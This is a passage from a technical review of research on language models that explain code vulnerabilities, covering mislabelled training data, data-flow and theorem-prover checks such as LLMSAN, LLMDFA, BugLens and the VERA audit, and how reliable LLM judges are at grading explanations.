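Some of the explanations were probably false because the functions came from three public collections with many mislabelled samples. According to Weyssow and colleagues, earlier studies found that only 60% of the labels in DiverseVul and 51.7% of those in CVEFixes, two of the three collections, were correct. A teacher model given a wrong "vulnerable" label has to explain a flaw that does not exist. Wrong labels in the test set would also lower every model's measured score.

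### Eight types of failure

Huang and colleagues then examined the students' explanations for their wrong verdicts. A language model, Qwen3.5-plus, compared each explanation with the teacher's and summarised the mistake. It grouped a sample of 3,000 summaries into eight types and assigned every failure to one of them.

| Type of failure | What the student does |
|---|---|
| Control flow | Misjudges which lines run, or in what order |
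| Library behaviour | Gives a wrong account of what a library function does or guarantees |
| Missing context | Ignores callers, earlier checks or the program's environment |
| Data types and arithmetic | Misreads number types, overflow or memory layout |
| Wrong category | Assigns a real problem to the wrong CWE, or reports one that does not meet the definition |
| Concurrency and lifetimes | Misjudges locks, reference counts or when memory is freed |
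| Trust and sanitisation | Treats cleaned data as dangerous, or misses that untrusted data needs a check |
| Invented code | Describes variables, calls or behaviour that the code does not contain |

False alarms often came from misread control flow and wrong beliefs about library functions. When Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was trained with unrelated safe code and tested on repaired code, misread control flow accounted for 32.0% of false alarms but only 6.1% of missed vulnerabilities, and wrong beliefs about library functions accounted for 17.7% and 5.2%. Missed vulnerabilities more often involved the wrong category or concurrency. Huang and colleagues do not name misjudged sanitisation or invented code among the leading causes, but if the student wrongly describes a real function as a sanitiser, the error could also count as a wrong belief about a library function.

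The proportions were similar whichever dataset the students had trained on. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the models' general limitations, not from a particular mix of training data. But the same kind of teacher wrote the explanations for both datasets, so patterns in its explanations could also have produced the similarity.

This method can't show whether students inherited their errors from the teacher. It treated the teacher's explanation as correct, so it would tend to miss any false claim that the teacher and student shared. It also excluded every answer with a correct verdict, and many of those answers probably contain wrong explanations.

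### When wrong traces do little harm

Experiments in mathematics suggest that student models can learn a great deal from traces with wrong content. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 traces, then repeated the training with traces that were wrong or damaged in various ways. The table shows average scores on four sets of mathematics problems.

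| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |

Training on traces that all ended in the wrong answer still gave about two-thirds of the benefit of training on correct ones, while shuffling the steps removed the benefit completely. Li and colleagues conclude that student models mainly learn the structure of reasoning, such as when to check a result or go back, and that the content of individual steps matters much less.

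*VulnLLM-R* gives a plausible reason this may not apply to vulnerabilities. A model that has seen a lot of mathematics can tolerate some wrong examples, but a small model still has to learn security facts from its training traces. The student in the mathematics experiment was also more than four times as large. *Position* describes the experiment as covering both mathematics and coding, but Li and colleagues ran the tests with damaged traces only on mathematics, though they trained other models on coding problems.

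Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues went further in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) and gave small models traces that belonged to different problems. They trained the models from scratch to find routes through mazes, using traces of a standard search algorithm so that a program could check every step. Models trained on swapped traces found routes about as well as those trained on correct ones, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar test with school mathematics, in which models trained on swapped traces fell far behind as problems required more operations. Vulnerabilities that involve several functions may be more like those longer problems than like the mazes.

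In the maze experiment, student models trained on swapped traces consistently wrote invalid traces, even when they found a correct route. Later reinforcement learning improved their routes but did not make the traces valid. This matters for code because a programmer repairing a flaw relies on the explanation, whereas someone who needs only a route can ignore the trace.

### Evidence that students inherit false claims

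The maze students are the clearest evidence that false content in training traces reappears in a student's own traces. The closest evidence for code comes from Li, Yu and Wang, whose student, trained on rationalised traces, cited CVE numbers with no basis in the code. They did not match these citations to particular training examples.

A student can also invent things for reasons other than flawed training data. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained small models to summarise news. On 22 very short articles, students of a reasoning model were faithful to the article 55% of the time, against 74% for students of an ordinary model of the same size. The difference was not statistically significant, and it may reflect how students cope with too little information more than any false claims in their training data. Students that analyse code without seeing its callers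 also have too little information.

None of these studies of code identified false claims in the teacher's traces and then counted how often the student made the same claims about new code, so they don't show how often a student trained on invented sanitisers or data paths will invent similar ones. It is still reasonable to expect students to copy a teacher's regular mistakes, given how the loss works and what happened with the mazes.

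## Checking claims by parsing and static analysis

A parser, which turns program text into a syntax tree, can check the claim that line 2 compares `n` with `MAX` and line 4 copies `size` bytes by finding both lines and confirming their order. A program cannot check a vaguer claim such as "the function validates its input before using it", because the sentence doesn't specify the input, the check or the use. Several research groups have therefore made models state their claims in a fixed form, such as a path or a list of operations, and compared that form with the code. Developers can use the same comparison to choose training examples, as *Graph Is the Verifier* does when it checks citations against a code property graph.

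### Data-flow paths as evidence

In 2024, researchers mostly at Purdue University built two early systems of this kind. *Sanitizing Large Language Models in Bug Detection with Data-Flow* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLMSAN, which makes a model support every bug report with a data-flow path. The path is a list of values and line numbers in which each value directly affects the next. The prompt includes a few buggy programs with their explanations and paths to show the model the format.

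The Java code below follows the pattern of one of their examples. Dividing an integer by zero makes the program crash.

```java
1   static int ratio(int x, int y) {
2       if (x != 0)
3           return y / x;
4       return x / y;
5   }
6   static void run(String input) {
7       int b = Integer.parseInt("123");
8       ratio(b, 0);
9       int c = Integer.parseInt(input);   // may be 0
10      ratio(0, c);
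11      c = b;
12  }
```

The code has one real bug. If the input is "0", `c` becomes 0 on line 9, line 10 passes it to `ratio` as `y`, and line 4 divides by it. A correct path lists those steps. LLMSAN puts each reported path through four checks:

- The type check uses a parser to confirm that the path starts and ends with the right kind of expression. For this bug, a path has to start at a number or a function call and end at a divisor.
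- The order check uses a parser to confirm that each line on the path can run before the next one.
- The functionality check asks a language model whether the first value could really be zero and whether the last one is really a divisor. The model sees only the function that contains the value.
- The reachability check asks a language model whether the value can get from each point to the next, given the conditions in between.

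Suppose a model outputs a path from `c` on line 11 to line 10 and then to the division on line 4. The order check rejects this path because line 11 runs after line 10, and the type check rejects it because it starts at a plain variable. Another false path might run from `parseInt("123")` on line 7 to the division on line 3. This path passes both checks, so only the language model can reject it, either because 123 is not zero or because line 2 stops a zero from reaching line 3.

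Wang and colleagues tested LLMSAN on 500 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, 100 for each of five bug types. With GPT-4, LLMSAN's checks raised average precision from 69.0% to 91.0%, while recall fell slightly, from 74.4% to 74.0%. Asking GPT-4 whether each path was valid worked much worse. For divide-by-zero bugs, GPT-4 rejected 45 of the 76 valid paths.

LLMSAN removed 46 false null-pointer paths, and its parser caught fewer of them than its language model did. The parser's type and order checks caught 16 and 8, while the language model's functionality and reachability checks caught 32 and 26. Some paths failed more than one check, so the parser alone would have caught at most 24.

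Results on real programs were weaker. On 39 malicious Android apps, GPT-4 produced 89 paths that passed all four checks, and 48 of these were valid. Wang and colleagues report the precision as 44%, but 48 out of 89 is 54%.

The method can fail when the language model isn't given all the relevant code. One false path passed every check even though it started on a branch that never runs. The branch's condition calls a helper function that always returns true. The model was given the function containing the branch but not the body of the helper, so it couldn't detect that the branch was dead.

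### Scripts and a theorem prover

The group's other system gives more of the work to conventional tools. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMDFA*, split the analysis into three steps:

1. The model writes a script that uses a parser to find sources and sinks. It revises the script until the script finds exactly the right ones in a set of example programs.
2. For each function, the model decides which values affect which others, with worked examples as a guide. LLMDFA joins these answers into paths that cross several functions.
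3. For each path from a source to a sink, the model writes a script that passes the conditions along the path to Z3, a theorem prover. Z3 works out whether all of them can be true at once.

In one of their examples, a zero flows into `b`, and a later line computes `a / b`, but only if the absolute value of `b` is greater than 1. The path therefore requires

*b* = 0 and |*b*| > 1,

which is impossible, so there is no bug on that line. GPT-3.5 reported one when it analysed the program without help.

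On a sample of data flows from the Android apps, LLMDFA with GPT-3.5 reached 75% precision and 61% recall, compared with 43% and 25% for GPT-3.5 alone. Most of the remaining errors came from the second step, where the model still reads the code itself. For example, it missed a flow through a function that contained a loop and error handling.

The third step can fail too, because Z3 solves whatever conditions it receives and the model may have translated them wrongly. In a closer look at 37 divide-by-zero programs, about 18% of the paths this step accepted were impossible.

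The group's next system, *RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), worked on whole projects. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read one function at a time and follow a suspicious value into other functions as needed. A validator then checked the order of the steps and whether the conditions along the path could all be true at once. RepoAudit found 40 real bugs, with a precision of 78.4%, in 15 projects averaging 251,000 lines of code.

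According to Hu and colleagues, RepoAudit's validator relies on a language model to spot contradictory conditions. Guo and colleagues argue that theorem provers take a lot of computation and often fail on loops, aliases and strings. Using a language model instead is reasonable for large projects, but it replaces an exact answer with another model's judgement.

All three systems check only reports of bugs. When a model labels code safe, it outputs no path to check, so the systems miss an invented sanitiser that leads to a "safe" verdict.

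### Sifting a static analyser's warnings

BugLens reverses the roles. A static analyser reports the data flow, and a language model decides whether it is dangerous. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel* (2025), built the system because analysers of the Linux kernel raise so many false alarms. BugLens takes the model through a series of steps modelled on program analysis:

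1. The model assumes that an attacker can set the untrusted value to anything, and it ignores every check in the code. If nothing harmful could follow, it dismisses the warning.
2. It works out the conditions under which the program reaches the dangerous operation.
3. It traces the value backwards and collects any code that seems to limit it.
4. For each piece of such code, it lists the possible paths, the conditions for taking each one, and the range of values that each one allows.
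5. It decides whether any harmful value can still get through.

The first step ignores checks because models tend to label code safe as soon as they find one. In an example from the paper, a function caps `num` at the size of an array, but only when a setting called `config` is on. A model that judges the code superficially would count this cap as a sanitiser. Step 4 requires the model to record that `num` keeps its full range when `config` is off.

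The prompts also explain to the model the difference between stopping on a bad value and forcing the value into range. Suppose a program computes `u = v + 1` and stops if `u` is negative. If it continues, `v` must be at least −1. If the program instead forces `u` into the range from 0 to 100, `u` is safe, but `v` could still be anything. A model that confuses the two cases will claim a limit on `v` that does not exist.

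The main test used 251 warnings from Suture, an academic analyser, of which 24 were real bugs. With OpenAI's o3-mini, BugLens dismissed 218 of the 227 false alarms and kept all 24 real bugs, which raised precision from 0.10 to 0.72. Suture's developers had dismissed four of the real bugs by hand.

The benefit depended heavily on the model. In a smaller test of 120 warnings with 22 real bugs, o3-mini missed 18 bugs when prompted only to judge whether each warning was real, and none with the full procedure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed one bug with the simple prompt and 13 with the full procedure, although its false alarms fell from 51 to 2. Li and colleagues suspect that some models become overconfident once they find something that looks like a check.

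BugLens has a model follow the steps of static analysis, but no program verifies them. BugLens also accepts the analyser's data flow without checking it. Five of the ten false alarms the researchers examined came from limitations of the analyser, such as inaccurate tracking through complicated data structures.

### When the static analyser is wrong

*Trusting the Tool* (October 2026) examines how models respond to false information from an analyser. The researchers wrote an analyser for C and C++ that lists each risky operation in a function, the conditions that always hold when the program reaches it, and anything the function fails to guarantee. They then gave models different versions of these notes with vulnerable and repaired functions, and asked them to judge the functions.

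Some of the notes attached to the functions were false. False assurances claimed that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked. One cited line 12 as a check on `pps_id`, although line 12 was just `return -1;`. False alarms claimed that the new check in a repaired function was missing or did not work. The models could have refuted either kind by reading the function.

The researchers compared each false note with true notes about the same operations. False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat detected from 75% to 64%. False alarms were expected to lower its accuracy on repaired functions but raised it from 67% to 79%. Apparently, an alarm prompts the model to inspect the operation, where it finds the check, while an assurance does not. In their written answers, models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

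To compare models that flag code more or less readily, the researchers measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

*A* = [*P*(safe | false assurance) − *P*(safe | true notes)] − [*P*(vulnerable | false alarm) − *P*(vulnerable | true notes)].

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. Assuming every answer contained a verdict, *A* for deepseek-chat is about 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23. A value of zero would mean the model followed both kinds of false note equally. The average over seven other models was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24.

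Assurances that a function was safe hardly changed the accuracy of qwen-plus on vulnerable functions, because it labelled most functions vulnerable anyway. The models also saw each function in isolation, with notes written for the experiment, and real analysers may make less convincing mistakes than those notes contained.

True notes raised accuracy by only two points. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs of functions, deepseek-chat judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When the researchers presented the notes as a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 correctly, because it called more functions safe after going through the list. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a fixed format can change a model's verdict.

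Telling models to treat assurances as claims to verify helped in initial tests but not on new data. Checking each note in a separate call and then showing the model which notes had failed worked better, raising deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 unseen pairs. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and not statistically significant.

### The four-block record

VERA, the auditing system that Hu and colleagues published in October 2026, checks the model's claims, including those it uses to support "safe" verdicts. The earlier results on leaks and shared false alarms came from VERA's fixed-format records. The model has to fill in a record with four blocks, and VERA compares the blocks with the code and with each other.

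For memory errors, the record tracks the state of each memory block, which can be null, allocated or freed. Allocation changes the state to allocated, and a call to `free` changes it to freed. A use-after-free is any access to a freed block, a double free is a call to `free` on a freed block, and a memory leak is an allocated block that cannot be reached from any pointer in scope.

The table shows the record for the cache example, in which the model wrongly believed that `cache_remove` frees the entry `e`.

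| Block | What the model must record | What it recorded here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Relevant pointers, their starting states, operations on them, and aliases | Pointer `e`, allocated; `cache_lookup` allocates it, `cache_remove` frees it, `e->refs` reads it |
| 2. Trace | Each execution path, and the change of state at each step | `cache_remove` changes `e` from allocated to freed; the program then reads `e->refs` |
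| 3. Weaknesses | A finding for each type of weakness | Use-after-free present |
| 4. Conclusion | The verdict and the rule that the code breaks | Vulnerable, because of a use-after-free |

The false claim about `cache_remove` now has its own entry instead of being part of a plausible sentence. The omissions are also easier to find because the first block should list every relevant operation.

### The eight checks

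VERA runs eight checks on each record. An ordinary program performs five, a language model performs two, and the remaining one uses both.

| Check | What it tests | Performed by |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether Block 1 lists the relevant variables and operations in the code, and no others | Program |
| Outside assumptions | Whether any claim depends on something the code doesn't show | Language model |
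| Path references | Whether every path used in the trace is one that the record declares | Program |
| Dead code | Whether the trace relies on code that obviously can't run, such as an `if (0)` block | Program |
| Trace coverage | Whether the trace skips an operation that Block 1 lists for the same variable | Program |
| State changes | Whether each change of state fits the operation, and the order fits the code | Program |
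| Aliases | Whether the record identifies pointers to the same memory and updates them together | Language model |
| Verdict consistency | Whether the trace, the weakness findings and the verdict agree | Program and language model |

In the cache example, the scope check finds that Block 1 omits both calls to `free` and the read of `e->name`. The state check rejects the claimed change from allocated to freed, because nothing in the code shows that `cache_remove` frees anything. The check for outside assumptions should flag the same claim, since it came from a stale comment.

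Only a comparison with the source code can reveal the missing operations. Trace coverage misses them because it compares the trace with Block 1, and they are absent from both. The verdict check should also pass the record, because the explanation is consistent with itself.

An audit ends with one of four results: no error, minor errors, major errors or an incomplete record. Minor errors are mostly claims that VERA cannot confirm, for instance because a called function is missing from the input. In the main experiment, five of the six models produced a usable record at least 97% of the time. The sixth, Nemotron 3 Nano, did so about 75% of the time.

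### Testing the checker with inserted errors

Measuring how many errors VERA catches would normally require people to label errors in many records. Hu and colleagues avoided this by inserting errors themselves, a software engineering technique called mutation testing. A program takes a record, preferably one in which VERA found no errors, and makes one known change. It might delete a step from the trace, add a variable that does not exist, reverse two state changes or flip the verdict. VERA then audits the altered record.

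The test applied 13 kinds of change to records written by Claude Sonnet 5, producing 2,768 altered records. Recall is the share of inserted errors that the intended check caught. The false-positive rate is the share wrongly flagged by a check among records with some other inserted error. The ranges below cover five weakness types and, for the two checks that rely mainly on a language model, three different models.

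| Check | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Path references | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| State changes | 1.00 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Verdict consistency | 1.00 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Trace coverage | 0.59–0.71 | 0.00 |
| Scope | 0.53–0.68 | 0.00 |
| Dead code | 0.44–0.91 | 0.00 |
| Outside assumptions | 0.20–1.00 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Aliases | 0.17–1.00 | 0.01–0.25 |

The paper's text gives more favourable figures than its table for trace coverage (91.5%) and state changes (no false positives). Language models that ran all eight checks on the same records usually either missed more of the errors that VERA's programs caught or raised more false alarms.

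The perfect scores are for errors that a program can find by comparing entries in the record with each other or with fixed rules. Scope errors are harder because VERA has to work out from the code what the record should contain. It recognises explicit calls to familiar functions such as `malloc` and `free`, but gives only a warning for less obvious operations, such as those inside a function it cannot see. Hu and colleagues chose this rule to avoid false alarms, but it makes VERA miss between a third and a half of scope errors.

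For outside assumptions, recall depended heavily on the language model. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 with GPT-4.1, from 0.41 to 0.55 with DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.90 to 1.00 with Mistral Large. The alias results varied even more and may rest on only a few cases per weakness type, since they are all simple fractions such as a sixth or a quarter. There were no inserted alias errors for unreleased resources.

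This is a fairly easy test for VERA because its designers also chose the errors. To check whether real errors are similar, they had three language models freely list the faults in 3,000 unaltered records. More than 99.95% of the 41,365 faults listed fitted one of VERA's eight categories. That supports the choice of categories, but an inserted error can still be easier to catch than a natural one in the same category. For example, a deleted step leaves a gap in an otherwise sound record, while a model that gets a function wrong may repeat the same mistake in all four blocks.

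As the paper describes it, the path check only confirms that the trace uses paths declared elsewhere in the record. A model could declare a path with a false condition, such as an error branch that runs when a pointer is not null, and the trace would still pass the check if it used that path consistently.

The low false-positive rates are also weak evidence about how often VERA is right when it flags an unaltered record. The researchers excluded errors that VERA had reported in a record before they altered it. If VERA wrongly flags the original record, it will usually flag the altered one in the same way, and the test won't count the mistake.

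### What a flagged record means

VERA often flagged unaltered records. For Claude Sonnet 5, 59% failed the scope check, 43% the state-change check and 66% the verdict-consistency check. These rates seem to conflict with *Trusting the Tool*'s earlier finding that models rarely misread program structure, but that finding came partly from short Python programs.

The difference probably comes from both the code and the standard. VERA audits C and C++ functions from real projects, and its scope check requires a complete list of relevant variables and operations. A record can fail because it omits a pointer that doesn't affect the verdict. Some of these failures may be harmless, unlike the missing calls to `free` in the cache example.

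Errors were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. Scope errors appeared in 51% of records with correct verdicts and 48% of those with incorrect ones, and state errors appeared in 39% of both. Hu and colleagues suggest that analysts could use VERA to filter out hallucinated reports. This could remove reports with bad explanations, but judging by these figures, the remaining verdicts would probably be no more accurate than the full set.

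### Code outside the slice, aliases and true citations

VERA is easy to apply because it works on a slice of a project and does not need to compile it. However, it cannot check claims about code outside the slice, such as the earlier claim about callers of `disk_seqf_stop`.

Aliases are hard to track even when the code is available. A parser can detect a direct assignment such as `q = p`, but a pointer may also pass through a structure, pointer arithmetic or another function. Tracking it reliably requires analysing the whole program. VERA uses a language model instead, with the uneven results described above.

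The evaluation covers five types of weakness in C and C++: use-after-free, double free, memory leak, null-pointer dereference and unreleased resource. All five are suited to tracking state changes. Adding another type requires defining its states, the operations that change them and the rule that a vulnerable program breaks. This should work for resources such as network connections, which a program opens, uses and closes, but many flaws depend on the size or content of a value rather than on such states.

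VERA also checks only what the model writes down. A short, vague record contains fewer claims to refute, so it may pass more easily than a detailed one. Hu and colleagues observed such sparse records from smaller open models.

The hardest errors to catch are false claims that cite real code. In the network example at the start, a model might claim that `n < MAX` keeps the copy within the buffer. A parser would confirm that the comparison exists, involves the right variable and runs before the copy, but the claim ignores the doubling of `n`. If `MAX` and the buffer size are both 100, a theorem prover could refute the claim by finding a value of `n` that satisfies *n* < 100 and 2*n* > 100. However, the prover would need both conditions, and a model that had overlooked the doubling would supply only the first.

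## Language models as judges of explanations

A parser can confirm that a line of code exists but often can't verify an explanation of what the line does. Researchers therefore use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the explanation. In some cases the judge compares the explanation with a correct account of the bug. In others it has only the code and the explanation, and must determine whether the explanation is true. Good judge models are reliable when they have a correct account for comparison, but the evidence that they are reliable without one is much weaker.

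### Comparing an explanation with a known cause

The finding that 30.3% of correct verdicts rest on wrong reasoning depends on GPT-5, which compared each stated cause with the reference cause. To test it, Lu and colleagues graded 400 answers by hand, half of which GPT-5 had marked as matching the reference and half as not matching. GPT-5 was wrong about 1.5% of the matches and 9% of the mismatches, so it was a slightly strict grader. If the errors were equally common among correct verdicts, correcting them would change the 30.3% to

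(725 × 0.91 + 1,669 × 0.015) / 2,394 ≈ 28.6%.

The judge's mistakes therefore make little difference to that result. GPT-5 also drafted the reference causes, so it may have favoured explanations that describe a bug the way it would. The human graders would probably have noticed a large bias, however.

GPT-5 was less reliable at identifying what had gone wrong. When it sorted faulty answers into the twelve types of failure, the overlap between its choices and the human reviewers' was 0.73 (the number of types both chose, divided by the number either chose). The counts for each type are therefore less certain than the count of wrong causes.

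*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar result. Two doctoral students in security graded 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. The judge had wrongly rejected the other two. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of 24 explanations of software failures, model judges and people largely agreed on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful next step, but agreed less on whether it was brief enough.

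These judges don't all apply the same standard. *From SFT to RL*, by Li, Yu and Wang, tells its judge to accept an explanation that names the right bug even if it also reports others, so an invented second bug doesn't lower the grade. *DREA* (2026) also checks the weakness type and how an attacker would exploit the flaw, and counts a plausible but different vulnerability as wrong.

A judge may also ignore the answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers to general-knowledge questions and found that judges often followed their own beliefs instead. The study did not test code, but the risk there would probably be greatest where the real cause contradicts common advice, as with the faulty `strncpy` call that Claude Sonnet 4.5 praised.

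### Differences between judge models

Li, Yu and Wang tested three judges on 400 analyses by Qwen3-4B of vulnerable code, and checked the grades by hand. GPT-4.1 mini made 59 mistakes, GPT-OSS-20B made five and GPT-OSS-120B made one. In all 59 of its mistakes, GPT-4.1 mini accepted a wrong explanation, usually because the weakness type was right or nearly right. The other two judges made mistakes by misreading the analysis, for example by claiming that it reported no vulnerability when it had reported one.

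GPT-4.1 mini's error rate of 14.75% makes it look like a better judge than it was. By Li, Yu and Wang's scores, Qwen3-4B finds the right cause in only about 8.6% of its attempts on vulnerable code, or roughly 35 times in 400. A judge that rejected every explanation would therefore have made about 35 mistakes, compared with GPT-4.1 mini's 59. Even if GPT-4.1 mini accepted all 35 right explanations, about 63% of those it accepted were wrong, so a developer who used it to filter training data would keep mostly bad examples.

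Comparing CWE numbers takes less compute than using a judge but is much less accurate. In another check of 400 answers from Qwen3-4B, the model correctly flagged 138 vulnerabilities but gave an acceptable CWE number for only 16. A filter based on CWE numbers would have kept those 16 explanations, nine of which gave the wrong cause, and discarded the other 122, about eight of which gave the right one.

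Li, Yu and Wang had also trained a model using GPT-OSS-120B's grades as a reward, so the model might have learned to produce answers that only that judge would grade highly. They graded it again with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Its success rate on the pair test was 20.89% with the new judge and 21.08% with the original. Agreement between the two judges was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely learned what one judge rewards, although both judges could make the same mistake.

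### Grading from the code alone

Hu and colleagues tested judges that were not given a reference answer. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large each graded ordinary prose explanations under two prompts, one asking for a general assessment and the other listing the eight kinds of error that VERA looks for. The table shows the range across the three models in how often they reported each kind, next to the rates at which VERA flagged structured records.

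| Type of error | VERA, on records | General judge, on prose | Judge with eight categories, on prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 59% | 4% | 29–64% |
| Path references | 17% | 3% | 11–70% |
| Trace coverage | 26% | 10–11% | 76–97% |
| State changes | 42% | 5–6% | 13–66% |
| Verdict consistency | 65% | 0% | 0–5% |

Hu and colleagues report that the general judge missed 86.8% of the records in which VERA's programs found errors.

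With the eight categories, the judges reported far more errors, too many in Hu and colleagues' view, and often contradicted one another. DeepSeek-V3 reported path errors in 70% of the explanations and GPT-4.1 in only 11%, so they disagreed on at least 59%. One judge must be wrong in each disagreement, so at least one of the two misjudged 29.5% or more of the explanations. Mistral Large reported missing steps in 97% of explanations, too many to help a developer decide which ones to trust.

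The same judge model gave different answers under the two prompts about whether an explanation contained any error in 57% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Some of this may reflect a stricter standard, since a list of eight possible faults encourages judges to report minor ones. But this comparison doesn't depend on VERA being right, so it is better evidence of unreliable judging than the 86.8%.

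### What the 86.8% figure measures

The 86.8% figure depends on VERA's flags being correct, but the test with inserted errors didn't show how often they are, and some may concern harmless omissions. In those cases, a judge that correctly approves a sound explanation is counted as missing an error.

Another difference is that the judge read prose while VERA read a structured record. A model can make a mistake in one that it doesn't make in the other. Some errors can occur only in a record, such as the path error VERA reports when a trace uses a path label that the record never declared. The largest gap in the table, 65% against 0%, is for conflicts between the findings, the trace and the verdict. A model that has to fill in all of these separately has more chances to contradict itself than one that writes a paragraph.

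Hu and colleagues illustrate the gap with the self-contradictory answer about `disk_seqf_stop` described earlier. The general judge approved the analysis and praised it for "tracing all relevant pointer/state paths". This looks like a real failure, but they describe the judge as reading the structured record here, which doesn't fit their account of the experiment.

The 86.8% figure is also hard to reproduce. In the paper's table of agreement between the two methods, the general judge missed at most 59% to 78% of the records that VERA flagged, depending on the judge model. Counting each type of error separately gives roughly 89%, so the 86.8% may be a share of errors, not records. The abstract gives the figure another meaning, that VERA exposes 87% of the errors that judges of prose miss. Measuring that would require an independent list of errors.

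The figure shows that a general judge's approval is a poor predictor of whether a structured record for the same function would pass VERA. It can't show what share of real errors such a judge misses. To measure that, people would have to grade the same explanations. Two experts did grade prose explanations for the 64 use-after-free pairs, but Hu and colleagues do not report how the language-model judges graded them.

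### Judges on structured records

The three models also ran all eight checks on the structured records with inserted errors that Hu and colleagues used to test VERA. The table gives recall, then the false-positive rate, for the six checks that VERA performs wholly or partly with a program. The ranges cover five weakness types.

| Check | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.53–0.75 / 0.03–0.15 | 0.69–0.79 / 0.17–0.30 | 0.98–1.00 / 0.00–0.02 |
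| Path references | 0.68–0.75 / 0.00–0.03 | 0.42–0.64 / 0.06–0.16 | 0.99–1.00 / 0.09–0.26 |
| Dead code | 0.20–0.35 / 0.00 | 0.22–0.55 / 0.01–0.05 | 1.00 / 0.15–0.22 |
| Trace coverage | 0.10–0.44 / 0.02–0.11 | 0.63–0.79 / 0.19–0.35 | 0.94–1.00 / 0.00–0.01 |
| State changes | 0.00–0.50 / 0.05–0.16 | 0.62–0.91 / 0.12–0.38 | 1.00 / 0.00–0.01 |
| Verdict consistency | 0.86–1.00 / 0.00 | 0.75–0.94 / 0.04–0.10 | 0.89–1.00 / 0.14–0.19 |

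All three models caught most of the conflicts between findings and verdict, while the judges of prose almost never reported such conflicts. A fixed format probably helps a judge detect contradictions. But the conflicts in the records were put there deliberately, and the prose may have contained few contradictions.

Hu and colleagues argue that language models are poor at noticing what is missing from a record, and that Mistral Large did well only because it flagged too much. Their table supports this for path references, dead code and verdicts. But for scope and trace coverage, Mistral Large caught nearly all the inserted errors with almost no false alarms, while VERA's programs caught only 53% to 71%.

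This result may look better than it is, because the scoring left out errors found before the alteration. If it left out every error a judge reported before that point, a judge that nearly always reports missing steps, as Mistral Large did with prose, would still appear to raise few false alarms.

Judges can also report errors that do not exist. GPT-4.1 checked a sound record for `SMB2_read`, a function in the Linux kernel, and reported a hallucinated state change at steps 12 and 15. Neither the record nor the source code contained that change.

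### Why omissions are hard to notice

A judge can check a false statement by looking for support for it in the code, but an omission, such as the missing calls to `free` in the cache example, leaves no statement to check.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a study outside vulnerability detection, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and had models review the lists. The models caught wrongly added entries six to seven times as often as missing ones.

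In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. On proposed code changes from GitHub, none of the 14 models had an F1 score above 40%. Three scored at least 86% when asked to find inserted lines instead. This comparison exaggerates how much harder missing lines are to find, because the inserted lines came from the Harry Potter books and would stand out in code.

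Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism that selects relevant tokens from the input. A deleted line has no tokens to select. Scores improved by 35.7% on average when a marker showed where each line had been. A judge of explanations can't have such markers, because nobody knows in advance where the gaps are.

Listing the expected contents first can help a judge notice omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight judge designs on clinical notes with one known error each. The judges scored the flawed note below the sound version in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt or combining several votes did not make the judges usable. The best prompt told the model to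 list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note. With this prompt, the model still missed most omissions, flagging 36.9% of the notes that had them and 6.2% of the sound ones.

VERA's scope check is similar, except that a program makes the list from the code. A reference answer also gives the judge something to look for. If it states that the function frees `e->name` before logging it, the judge only has to check whether the explanation mentions this. That probably explains part of the difference between grading with and without a known cause.

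### Questions that parsing cannot settle

Some questions still need a judge because the answer depends on meaning. A program can't easily determine whether "the name is read after release" and "the logger uses a dangling pointer" describe the same bug. It also can't determine whether a comment, function name or supposed project convention is enough to support a claim about code outside the input. VERA uses language models to look for assumptions about code outside the input, follow aliases, and check whether a written justification fits the recorded steps.

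Judges disagree most on questions like these. When Hu and colleagues had the three models list faults freely in the same 3,000 records, GPT-4.1 reported unsupported assumptions 421 times, Mistral Large 874 times and DeepSeek-V3 2,972 times. VERA asks the judges separate questions about each claim, but its success with inserted assumptions still depended heavily on the judge model. The results were much the same when a language model ran all eight checks, so the choice of model mattered more than the system around it.

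## Building explanations from recorded program runs

In the network example at the start, an `n` of 99 makes `size` 198. Anyone who can run the program can check that value directly, without a parser or a judge. A model that explains code without running it has to work out such values itself, and sometimes gets them wrong. Several research groups have therefore recorded real runs and used the records to write or check explanations used to train models.

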